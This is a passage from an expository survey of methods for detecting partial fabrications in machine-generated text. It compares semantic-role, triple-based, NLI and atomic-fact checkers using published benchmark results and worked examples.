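SRLScore did about as well as the specialised metrics of its time. The tests used three sets of machine-written news summaries that people had rated for consistency with the article. Two come from the QAGS collection. One has 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the other has 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum). The third set, SummEval, has summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BARTScore and CoCo rely on the probability a language model assigns to the summary.

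| Metric | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore (news version) | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| CoCo (span version) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| SRLScore (base version) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

None of the differences between SRLScore, BARTScore and CoCo is statistically significant. SRLScore's figures are also slightly inflated, because the table uses the best-performing similarity function for each dataset. On XSum, where summaries reword their articles heavily, even SRLScore's advantage over ROUGE-1 is not significant.

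The parts of the method seem to help, though the evidence is uneven. Cutting the tuples down to agent, relation and patient lowered the correlation on SummEval from 0.43 to 0.41, a small but significant difference. Leaving out the division by filled weights lowered it to 0.38, but that difference was not significant. The largest drop came from comparing only tuples with the same agent and verb, as Goodrich and colleagues did. With three-slot tuples, this lowered the correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries from 0.62 to 0.45.

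Two of the XSum summaries show this weakness. In one, the cricketer Chris Tremlett became "James Tremlett". Human raters gave this summary 0, but SRLScore gave it 0.87. Three of the five words in "Former England seamer James Tremlett" occur in the article's version, and the verb and the patient match, so the score is (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.87. The harmless change from "fast bowler" to "seamer" lowered the score as much as the wrong name did. In the other summary, the head of an advertising firm "will resign", where the article has "is to step down". The raters gave this summary 1, but SRLScore gave it 0.10.

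*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* attributes the first failure to "bottom-up scoring", in which every correct part earns credit. People tend to use "strike-out scoring", in which one mistake is enough to fail the whole summary. A detector could do the same by flagging any claim whose worst slot scores below a threshold. That would catch James Tremlett and claim B, but with these similarity functions it would also flag the resignation and claim A.

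Strike-out scoring also requires very reliable slot comparisons. If a checker judges each slot of a faithful claim correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a five-slot claim passes only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Later work has therefore focused on better ways to judge each part.

### A verdict for each role

*FACTIFY-5WQA* (Rani, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2023) uses SRL to turn a claim into questions about who, what, when, where and why, and gives each answer its own verdict instead of taking an average. One of the dataset's 391,041 claims is that Moderna's lawsuits against Pfizer-BioNTech show that COVID-19 vaccines were under development before the pandemic. The "who" part is true, since Moderna did sue. The "what" and "when" parts are false, because the patents in dispute cover a general technology that is older than the pandemic. The claim gives no place or reason, so the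 "where" and "why" verdicts are left undecided.

Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, developed the most thorough version of this approach, called QASemConsistency. Their program writes one short question and answer for each role of each verb, and also for nouns that describe events, such as "death". Claim B would give pairs like these:

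- Who enrolled someone? Dr Osei's team. (supported)
- Who was enrolled? 420 patients. (not supported)
- Where was someone enrolled? In Accra. (supported)

Ordinary readers can judge such pairs without learning any linguistic notation. In one real example, a summary described an inquest into the death of a man "who died of measles". The article said that he had measles but that the cause of death was still unknown. The pair "Who died? A man" is supported, and the pair "How someone died? From measles" is not. Overall, 7 of the 12 pairs are supported. When the researchers instead split the summary into five short factual statements, only one was supported, because most mixed a true part with a false one. Both methods would flag the summary, but the role-based pairs show more precisely what is wrong with it.

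Cattan and colleagues trained crowd workers to label 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers by AI search engines, with three workers judging each pair. For 27% of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs and not others. So partial fabrication is common even within a single event, and one verdict on the whole event would often hide which parts the source supports.

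The workers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.67 and 0.78, compared with 0.35 when earlier annotators had marked unsupported words in news summaries. Part of the gain may come from the training. Checking pairs also helped people find errors that others had overlooked. Of 74 summaries, ten had passed the earlier check but contained at least one unsupported pair. Inspection confirmed errors in seven of the ten. In one, the United States had suspended talks "to try to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but in the article, the channels existed to sustain one.

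The share of supported pairs also tracks how large people judge the error to be. Other annotators compared two summaries of the same article and said which was more consistent, and by how much. Over 37 comparisons, the difference in the share of supported pairs had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their answers, versus 0.11 for the earlier word markings. On 16 pairs of biographies, all the methods did well, and the sample was too small to tell them apart.

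These results depend on human judgements of the pairs. Models were less reliable. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy on the pairs.

| Model | News summaries | Biographies | Search answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (entailment model, 11 billion parameters) | 61.4% | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| MiniCheck (entailment model, 0.8 billion) | 70.4% | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 75.7% | 82.4% | 79.2% |

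The correlation on news summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.54 when GPT-4o's verdicts replaced human ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

The question format seems to help. When Cattan and colleagues had a small language model rewrite the pairs as statements ("John ate something"), the balanced accuracy of another model, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points. They suggest that the question makes the role explicit. The drop may also come from mistakes the small model made while rewriting.

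### Testing a role without its verb

A role loses much of its meaning when a checker tests it alone. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built a system that does this for a shared task on marking the wrong words in chatbot answers. GPT-4 first writes a background text from the question. An SRL program then splits the answer into roles, and an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, compares each role with the background text. The system combines the result with a measure of how confident the chatbot was in those words:

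refined score = α × entailment + (1 − α) × confidence.

It marks a role as wrong if the refined score is below 0.5. One answer placed a swimmer's medal "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". The entailment probability was 1.1% and the confidence was 0.111, giving a refined score of 0.051. These numbers imply that α is about 0.6.

The confidence measure probably depends only on the number of tokens in a role, not on the chatbot's confidence. The published formula takes e to the power of each token's logit (the raw score the chatbot gave it), divides by the sum over all tokens and averages the results. The task's data contain only one logit per token. If the sum covers the tokens of the role, the fractions add up to 1, and the average for a role of n tokens is always 1/n. The example fits this reading, since the phrase has nine tokens, counting the comma, and 1/9 is 0.111. A one-token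 role would then pass with an entailment probability of 17%, while a nine-token role would need 76%. Short roles would therefore get the weakest check, even though partial fabrications often consist of a single wrong name or number.

The entailment model also receives only the phrase, without its verb. It may still detect a wrong year, but it will miss a role swap, because "the company" and "the regulator" both occur in the source. The question-answer pairs of Cattan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the verb in the question.

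On English answers, the overlap between the words the system marked and the words annotators marked was 0.358, where 1 is a perfect match. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir also report that GPT-4 confirmed 83% of the marked errors. This is weak support, because GPT-4 had also written the text the system checked against.

### Checking triples

Many recent detectors use triples, which are simpler than seven-slot tuples and have only a subject, a relation and an object. Claim B becomes (Dr Osei's team, enrolled, 420 patients), (Dr Osei's team, enrolled patients in, Accra) and (Dr Osei's team, enrolled patients in, 2021). Only the first is false, so checking each triple locates the error about as well as checking each role.

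Osmanaj (2025), in *Offene Informationsextraktion zur Faktenprüfung großer Sprachmodelle*, a thesis at TU Wien, has GPT-4o extract triples from both the answer and the source and then decide which answer triples the source triples support. To test this, a language model wrote answers to 60 biomedical questions and planted errors of three types, each designed to be hard to spot:

- Absolute fabrication adds something with no basis in the source, such as a patient group from 2022.
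- Contextual fabrication adds a false detail closely related to the source's content.
- Detail modification changes a detail. In one answer, "approximately 25%" of thyroid tumours became "exactly 30%".

| Type of error | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fabrication | 38 of 42 | 90.5% |
| Contextual fabrication | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| Detail modification | 39 of 46 | 84.8% |

Changed details were the hardest to catch, as one would expect, but the gap of about six points is roughly the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Also, each "absolute" fabrication was an extra statement in an otherwise accurate answer, not a complete fabrication like claim C.

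Overall, the detector caught 88% of the false triples and wrongly flagged 18% of the true ones. Because true triples were far more common, only 106 of its 214 flags were correct. RefChecker, an earlier method that checks one triple at a time against the source text, caught every false triple but also flagged 76% of the true ones.

The instructions made a large difference. With a short prompt, GPT-4o caught only 45% of the errors. With a detailed prompt that included an instruction to reject even slight differences in numbers, it caught 91% but also flagged 37% of the true triples. The final prompt added a request for brief reasoning, and with it GPT-4o caught 88% of the errors and flagged 18% of the true triples. Osmanaj compared the prompts on the same questions used to calculate these figures, so the figures could be too optimistic, but the results on questions about hormones and RNA were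 similar.

If a system extracts triples from the source and misses a fact, a faithful claim about that fact will look fabricated. RefChecker and the newer *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) avoid this by checking the answer's triples directly against the source text. Enoki uses an entailment model for this check. It also records which words in the answer each triple came from, so it can highlight the words behind a failed triple without a further matching step. Its extractor can be a large language model, a smaller trained model or a set of rules. According to the abstract, Enoki rivals strong claim-checking systems with fewer resources and locates wrong words and names better than they do.

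The smaller extractor learned from triples that a large language model had produced, and it can miss details. *Enoki OpenIE Encoder*, s-nlp's documentation for the model, gives the example input "Apple acquired Beats Electronics for $3 billion in 2014". The output has one triple for the company and one for the price, but none for the year, so a wrong year would go unchecked. The example keeps only triples with a confidence of at least 0.7, and a lower threshold might recover the year.

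The online demonstration of *Enoki* includes a note that highlighted words are not necessarily false. In an example from Osmanaj's thesis, the source excerpt did not mention that a thyroid hormone receptor also regulates P450R, so the detector flagged that statement, even though the dataset's correct answer includes the gene.

### Where role comparison breaks down

All these methods inherit the mistakes of the program that finds the parts. The one that Cattan and colleagues trained had an F1 of 75.9% on verbs and 72.4% on event nouns, even though an answer needed only 30% overlap with the right words to count as correct. When the program misses a role, these methods don't check that role for errors.

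Information can also appear under an unexpected label. Many SRL programs number a verb's roles instead of naming them, and what a number means depends on the verb. Rani and colleagues tabulated which labels correspond to which questions and found that only about 26% of "where" answers carried the label for location, while 57% carried one of two numbered labels. A checker that searched for places only under the location label would miss most of them.

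Pronouns can cause mismatches. If the source says "They enrolled 240 patients" and the summary says "Dr Osei's team enrolled 240 patients", the agents do not match, even if "they" refers to the team. SRLScore has an optional step that finds all the expressions for the same person or thing and makes a copy of the tuple for each. This step raised the correlation on XSum from 0.20 to 0.27 but lowered it slightly on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, from 0.67 to 0.65. It also increased the time per summary from 2.4 to 19.3 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for BARTScore.

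Facts spread over several sentences are harder still. Suppose the source reads "Dr Osei's team enrolled 240 patients. The trial ran in Accra in 2021." A claim that correctly combines the two sentences matches the first tuple on only three of its five slots, so it scores 0.6, less than claim B scores against the original source. A language model given all the source triples at once can combine them, and Osmanaj prompts it to do so.

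SRLScore misses events expressed as nouns. For example, it finds no event in "the enrolment of 240 patients" because the phrase has no verb. QASemConsistency covers such nouns, but not adjectives. If the source mentions John's red car and the claim says that John's blue car was damaged, the method rejects "John's blue car" as a whole and cannot single out the colour. It also does not check how sentences relate to each other. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, John misses a train and arrives late. A claim that puts the two events in the opposite order produces the same question-answer pairs, although it reverses cause and effect.

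Results also vary with the quality of the tools available for a language. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir tested their system on Arabic with two programs for finding roles. The overlap with the annotators' markings was 0.205 with one and 0.28 with the other, both below the English figure.

Implied content is a problem in any language. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a source in which boiling water spilled on Max's hand. It supports the claim that water hotter than 80 degrees Celsius spilled on his hand, but no phrase in the source matches "80 degrees". A reader who knows the boiling point of water can see that the claim follows, but comparing slots word by word cannot establish this, however accurately a program has labelled the roles.

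## How does natural language inference test a claim against its source?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and chooses among three labels:

- Entailment: if the premise is true, the hypothesis is true.
- Contradiction: if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false.
- Neutral: the premise leaves the hypothesis open.

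NLI models learn from pairs of texts that people have labelled, so the labels they assign reflect ordinary reading more than strict logic. For example, a team that enrolled 420 patients also, strictly speaking, enrolled 240, but most readers would say that the two figures conflict.

A detector checks a claim by using the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. This can work where comparing roles fails. In the boiling-water example, a model that has learned enough about water can give the claim a high probability of entailment.

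### Three probabilities for each pair

The model computes a raw score for each label and converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are e, n and c, then

P(entailment) = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c)),

and the other two probabilities have the same form. Raw scores of 4, 0.5 and −0.6, for example, become 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. With the sentence about Dr Osei as the premise, a good model might give the values below, which are invented for illustration.

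| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A (light paraphrase) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Claim B (420 for 240) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Added detail ("with a government grant") | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Claim C (different study) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Claim C is neutral because a trial in Accra does not rule out another in Oslo. A complete fabrication can therefore contradict its source less than a claim with one wrong number does.

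Most NLI models are cross-encoders, which take both texts as a single input with a marker between them. The representation of each word depends on every other word in either text, so the representation of 420 in the claim can depend on the 240 in the source. An embedding model encodes each text separately, and if the embeddings do not preserve the difference between 240 and 420, no later comparison can recover it. Cross-encoders are slower because they need a new run for every pair of texts, whereas a program can embed 50 source sentences once and reuse the results for any number of claims.

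Sinha's cross-encoder reads the claim and source together, but it did barely better on HaluEval than the embedding models. A model also needs training examples in which a small difference changes the correct label.

### Why one wrong detail should be enough

A claim follows from its source only if every part of it does. Its probability can therefore be no higher than that of its least likely part:

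P(whole claim) ≤ min P(part).

Suppose the source makes four parts of claim B 99% likely and the number 2% likely. The average over the five parts is 0.80, roughly what SRLScore reported. But the whole claim can be at most 2% likely, however many correct details surround the number. In principle, NLI therefore applies the "strike-out" scoring people tend to use.

Trained models often don't behave this way, because nothing in their design enforces the inequality. In an example from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), a news article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. One summary said that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five NLI models in the study gave this incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%.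 Four rated it above a correct sentence about the same house, and the fifth, a version of BERT, gave the correct sentence 99% and the incorrect one 96%.

Every word of the false sentence occurs in the article's sentence, in the same order. Falke and colleagues cite earlier evidence that NLI models rely on this kind of word overlap as a shortcut. The shortcut works on much of the training data, where hypotheses that share many words with their premise are often true, but it fails on partial fabrications because they usually copy most of their source.

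The training pairs are also unlike the text that detectors check. SNLI, a standard collection, consists of sentences about image captions. Captions rarely contain figures like 240, so a model trained on them has few examples from which to learn that swapping one three-digit number for another matters more than swapping "enrolled" for "recruited". Numbers and technical detail remain difficult. On MedFabric, an NLI detector reached a macro F1 of only 56.6% even when it had the correct passage.

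### Flag contradictions, or everything that does not follow?

A detector can flag a claim either when the probability of contradiction is high or when the probability of entailment is low. With a threshold of 0.5, the two rules give different results for the invented probabilities above.

| Claim | Contradiction above 0.5 | Entailment below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A | Pass | Pass |
| Claim B | Flag | Flag |
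| Added grant | Pass | Flag |
| Claim C | Pass | Flag |

The contradiction rule misses invented additions and even claim C, so it is suitable only if unsupported details are acceptable. Falke and colleagues count neutral content as an error because everything in a summary should follow from its article. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues do the same for paraphrases in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025). If the source is "it is cold and wet", they treat "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination but accept "it is cold", which only omits a detail. Their NLI models have just two labels, entailment and not-entailment, so they apply the stricter rule automatically.

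The stricter rule produces more false alarms because it flags true background knowledge that the source doesn't mention and valid inferences that the model fails to make. A flag also doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or just doesn't support it. In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, Yang and Huang (2026) took the premise "I am a dog" and got an entailment score of 0.023 for "I am a cat" and 0.022 for "You are a cat". The first hypothesis contradicts the premise, while the second is about someone else. A user correcting a claim would want to know which problem it has, and the contradiction and neutral probabilities can help with that.

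*Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes HaluMap, a system that maps both the entailments and the contradictions between a source and an output, then adjusts the predictions using relations within each text. According to the abstract, it beats other NLI methods that need no extra training by five percentage points.

### Scoring sentence against sentence

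Sources are usually longer than the one-sentence premises on which NLI models train. Falke and colleagues therefore compared each sentence of a summary with each sentence of its article:

score = (1/n) × Σ over summary sentences s of [max over article sentences d of P(d entails s)],

where n is the number of summary sentences. The maximum reflects the assumption that one supporting sentence is enough, and the average reflects the requirement that every summary sentence needs support.

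They used the score to choose among candidate summaries of the same article. In a development set of 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the summariser's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. Choosing by BERT's score reduced this to 28.0%, but choosing by the score of an older model, decomposable attention, raised it to 51.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random. For a test on 100 new articles, they used a model called ESIM because they did not yet have the BERT version, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%.

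This last result is weaker evidence that NLI does not work on summaries than its reputation suggests. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and made 14 worse, a difference that could easily be chance, and the most promising model was not included in the final test. Stronger evidence comes from 373 pairs of sentences, each pairing a correct and an incorrect sentence with the same source sentence. ESIM ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, while people chose it in 16.1%. ESIM had scored 88.5% on SNLI, a standard NLI test, but that performance did not carry over to generated text.

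Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, revived the approach. Their method arranges the entailment probabilities in a matrix, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence. Here is their example, with four document sentences and three summary sentences:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
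| Document 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest value | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The matrix shows that the third summary sentence has no support. Given the whole document and the whole summary at once, the same kind of model still produced an entailment probability of 0.91.

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest values, as Falke and colleagues did, and gets 0.67. Averaging brings back the dilution problem at the level of the summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Taking the lowest value instead would give 0.04, but it would also cause more false alarms, because one mistakenly low score for a faithful sentence would be enough to flag the summary.

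The other version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. It sorts the values in each column into bins and counts how many fall in each. With five equal bins, the first column becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1] and the third becomes [4, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The layer multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to score the sentence. The summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and learned the weights from 10,000 summaries, some of which contained errors inserted by a program.

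The extra layer makes the score less dependent on a single extreme value. Suppose a model wrongly gives claim B a high entailment score for 1% of irrelevant sentences, and the errors are independent. In an article of 50 sentences, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and one is enough for the claim to pass under the maximum rule. A single error can also make the contradiction rule wrongly flag a claim. For example, the model may treat a sentence about a different trial, such as one with 420 patients in Kumasi in 2022, as contradicting claim A.

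Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of news summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the six. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the document.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| NLI on the whole document | 61.3% |
| QuestEval | 69.4% |
| SummaC, highest values averaged | 72.1% |
| SummaC, trained layer | 74.4% |

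The trained version of SummaC ranged in accuracy from 62.7% on one collection to 89.5% on another. Each collection had its own threshold, chosen on labelled examples from that collection, so accuracy would probably be lower on a new kind of text without such examples. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

### Did splitting the text make the difference?

The results in *SummaC* suggest that the choice of model and training data contributed to the earlier failures at least as much as whole-document input did. Laban and colleagues attribute those failures to feeding whole documents to models trained on single sentences, but Falke and colleagues had already split their texts and used essentially the same formula. The next table shows the simpler version with two NLI models. One was trained only on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of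 writing. The other was also trained on VitaminC, which includes near-identical evidence sentences in which a small edit changes whether a claim is supported.

| Document unit | Summary unit | MNLI only | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

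Splitting both texts raised the first model's score by 14 points but did not improve the second's. Decomposable attention trained on SNLI, one of the models that failed in Falke and colleagues' tests, reached only 56.9% even with sentence pairs. This is encouraging for detecting partial fabrication, because training on VitaminC exposes a model to the kind of small difference that separates claim B from its source. CS-CLIP improved at matching captions to images after similar training.

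The choice of label mattered less. With the better NLI model, the trained layer reached 74.4% using entailment scores alone, 72.5% using contradiction scores alone and 74.0% using all three labels. The two simple decision rules may still perform differently from each other, because the layer learns from the full distribution of scores and can pick up patterns that a fixed threshold on contradiction would miss.

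### Evidence in more than one place

Comparing a claim with one source sentence at a time fails when no single sentence supports the whole claim. Yang and Huang illustrate this with the hypothesis that CityA is the capital of CountryA.

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

A detector that takes the higher of the two separate scores would reject the claim at any ordinary threshold. The score for the joined text is only moderate, perhaps because CityA could be the capital of a province.

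Longer premises help only up to a point. In *SummaC*, pairs of neighbouring document sentences did slightly better than single sentences with the trained layer (74.7% against 74.4%), but the missing sentence may be in another passage. Joining all the passages can exceed the NLI model's length limit, so that the model never receives part of the evidence. It also allows false combinations, as pooling roles across a document does. For example, a text that covers both the Accra and the Kumasi trials contains every word of claim B.

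Yang and Huang try to join only the passages that belong together. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the passages into chunks and filter out questions, opinions and other non-factual sentences.
2. Compute an embedding for each chunk and link the chunks that are no further apart than average.
3. Find the shortest path between every two chunks, and count how many paths use each link.
4. Merge chunks along the busiest links first, up to 1,024 tokens per group.
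5. Compute the entailment probability of the answer for each group, and average these using each group's relevance to the answer as its weight.

An answer passes if the weighted average exceeds 0.4. Busy links tend to connect clusters of related text, so the method uses them to find passages that might complete each other. It cannot test whether the combined passages make logical sense, as Yang and Huang acknowledge.

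The test has 72,391 examples from HotPotQA, a collection of questions that each need facts from two documents. A language model wrote the false answers at three levels: a wrong entity, a partly correct answer with a wrong detail, and correct facts combined wrongly. The table gives accuracy on the last level, where guessing scores 50%.

| NLI model | Parameters | Alone | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
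| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.3 billion | 54.7% | 78.3% |
| MiniCheck | about 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Small models gained the most, and TrueTeacher gained nothing. Part of the improvement comes from components other than the grouping, since accuracy with HHEM was still 63.1% when only the grouping was removed.

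The final average can undo some of the benefit of grouping. If one group supports an answer with a probability of 0.84 and the others score zero, the answer passes only when the supporting group has at least 48% of the total relevance weight. A search that returns many relevant-looking passages could make a well-supported answer fail.

Results on RAGTruth are less convincing. Yang and Huang report an overall F1 of 72.2%, against 54.3% for HHEM alone. But on the business descriptions, their detector's precision was 39.7%, below the 64.3% that flagging every answer would have given, so its flags were less reliable than random ones. The overall F1 is also inconsistent with the results for the three tasks. Pooling those results by the number of hallucinated answers in each task reproduces HHEM's overall score, but gives Yang and Huang's detector an F1 of about 55%, almost no improvement. The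 HotPotQA results are therefore better evidence for grouping, though they concern questions designed to require two documents.

### Testing a sentence before it is finished

A score for a complete claim does not show which word is wrong. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) applies NLI to unfinished sentences. It defines a prefix, the first part of a text, as entailed if some sensible continuation would make a complete text that the source entails. "Dr Osei's team enrolled" passes because "240 patients" could follow. "Dr Osei's team enrolled 420 patients" fails, as does every longer prefix of claim B, so the error is at the point where the score drops.

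The researchers trained their one-billion-parameter model first on complete summaries and then on prefixes of summaries with known errors. They tested it on two sets of prefixes. One came from SummEdits, where a language model had made a single small change to a news summary, such as swapping a name or adding a negation, and a person had judged the result. The other came from RAGTruth summaries. The table gives F1 for finding unfaithful prefixes, and its second row shows the same model before its training on prefixes.

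| Model | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9% | 33.3% |
| Trained on complete summaries | 69.8% | 27.5% |
| Trained on prefixes as well | 78.1% | 47.6% |

Half of the SummEdits prefixes are unfaithful, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 66.7%. Models trained on complete text improved little on that baseline, while training on prefixes brought a clear improvement. The RAGTruth scores are lower partly because errors are rarer there, which reduces precision. Early errors are the hardest to find. When the prefix covered less than a third of its sentence, F1 was 27.0% with the extra training on prefixes and 4.9% without it.

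Some errors have no clear starting point, which complicates both the labels and the scores. For example, the prefix "Dr Osei's team did not enrol" is still faithful under the definition, because it could continue "more than 240 patients", which the source supports. But the procedure for labelling SummEdits would mark the prefix as unfaithful if the finished sentence denied the enrolment.

Harary and colleagues also use the NLI model to prevent errors while a language model writes a summary. The NLI model scores each likely next token. If the entailment probability p is below 0.5, the program adds λ × log(p / (1 − p)) to that token's raw score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is negative, so the token becomes less likely. With λ = 1, the penalty is about 0.4 at p = 0.4 and 2.2 at p = 0.1. On XSum, this method raised the share of supported sentences from an eight-billion-parameter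 Llama model from 81.5% to 87.0%, and the average time per summary from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds. Support was also measured by an entailment model, which might miss the same errors as the one that guided the writing, but ratings by GPT-4.1 improved too.

### NLI models against language models

On short texts, a small NLI model can perform about as well as much larger language models, at least those of 2024. Gogoulou and colleagues gave each detector a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, and the detector had to pick the one that contained an error. People had constructed many of the errors by changing a name, number, date or tense or by adding a negation, so most were partial fabrications. The test had 119 paraphrase examples per language and 100 translation examples per direction. The table gives F1, averaged over six English prompts for the two language models.

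| Task | NLI model | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Swedish paraphrase | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| French to English | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| German to English | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The averages include results from some poor prompts. With its best prompt, Llama reached 0.94 on English paraphrases. Invalid answers such as "both" also counted as wrong, whereas the NLI model always produced a valid choice.

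The test suits NLI unusually well because the sources are single sentences and the detector only has to rank two alternatives, so it needs no threshold. A detector that gives the good paraphrase 0.95 and the bad one 0.90 ranks them correctly. But in ordinary use claims arrive one at a time, and a threshold of 0.5 would pass both.

The most impressive result for NLI comes from very small samples. In a benchmark of six detection methods, NLI had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the next method, but each AUC in that average came from one model's answers to eight questions. With four right and four wrong answers, reversing the order of one right-wrong pair changes the AUC by 0.06. In a larger run, with 600 answers from smaller models, NLI scored 0.584 and came third. Its entailment scores averaged about 0.9 whether the answers were right or wrong. Both runs labelled answers by comparing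 them with known correct answers, so they measured factuality and provide little evidence of how well NLI checks a claim against a supplied source.

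## Should a claim be split into smaller facts before it is checked?

NLI models often accept a claim that is wrong in one detail. One remedy is to split the claim into its smallest checkable statements, called atomic facts, and check each one separately. This shows which part of the claim is wrong, but it may not make the overall verdict more accurate. Splitting improved accuracy in some experiments and made no difference or reduced it in others.

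### From one claim to several facts

The usual procedure, known as decompose-then-verify, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. A search finds the passages in the source that bear on each fact.
3. An NLI model or a language model judges each fact against those passages.
4. A rule combines the verdicts into one.

For claim B, the procedure might give these results:

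| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Dr Osei's team enrolled patients. | Supported |
| Dr Osei's team enrolled 420 patients. | Contradicted (the source has 240) |
| Dr Osei's team enrolled patients in Accra. | Supported |
| Dr Osei's team enrolled patients in 2021. | Supported |

Only the fact about the number fails. Comparing roles or triples locates the error in much the same way, but atomic facts are ordinary sentences, so any NLI model can check them.

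The procedure goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), as *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) notes. FActScore splits a text, such as a biography, into atomic facts and reports the share that a reference such as Wikipedia supports.

The split has to be accurate, because a later step cannot check a fact that the splitter left out. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests for a good set of facts: each fact must follow from the original text, the facts together must cover everything checkable in it, and each must make sense alone. "The number was 420" would fail the last test because a reader can't tell what the number counts.

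A splitter can also correct an error by accident. If a language model is given the article while splitting claim B, it may write the article's 240 instead of the claim's 420, which removes the fabrication before the claim is checked. Some systems therefore hide the source from the splitter or tell it to copy the claim's wording exactly.

Different splitters produce very different numbers of facts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger ran several on the same 200 answers from GPT-4. One that extracts triples produced 5,198 facts, and one that writes full sentences produced 10,686.

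### Combining the verdicts

FActScore averages the verdicts. If a claim has k facts and one is false, the average is (k − 1)/k, which is 0.9 for ten facts. The average is a reasonable measure of how much of a text is right, but it hides a single error, as SRLScore's average does. The average also depends on the splitter. Claim B scores 0.75 with the four facts above and would score higher with a finer split.

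The alternative, strike-out scoring, flags a claim if any of its facts fails the check. False alarms become more likely as the number of facts grows. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true facts and its errors are independent, a faithful claim with k facts is flagged with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Facts in the claim | Average with one false fact | False alarms under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
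| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 64% |

If the checker's errors were independent, it could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of true facts to keep false alarms at 5% for a claim with ten facts. In practice the errors are not independent, because a search that misses the right passage can make every fact fail at once. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, the false alarm rate for a ten-fact claim can be anywhere from 5% (if the errors always coincide) to 50% (if they never do).

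One compromise is to flag a claim only if at least two of its facts fail the check. With ten facts and independent errors, this cuts false alarms from 40% to 9%. But it would miss most claims with one false fact, because it flags them only when the checker also wrongly rejects a true fact, which happens 37% of the time.

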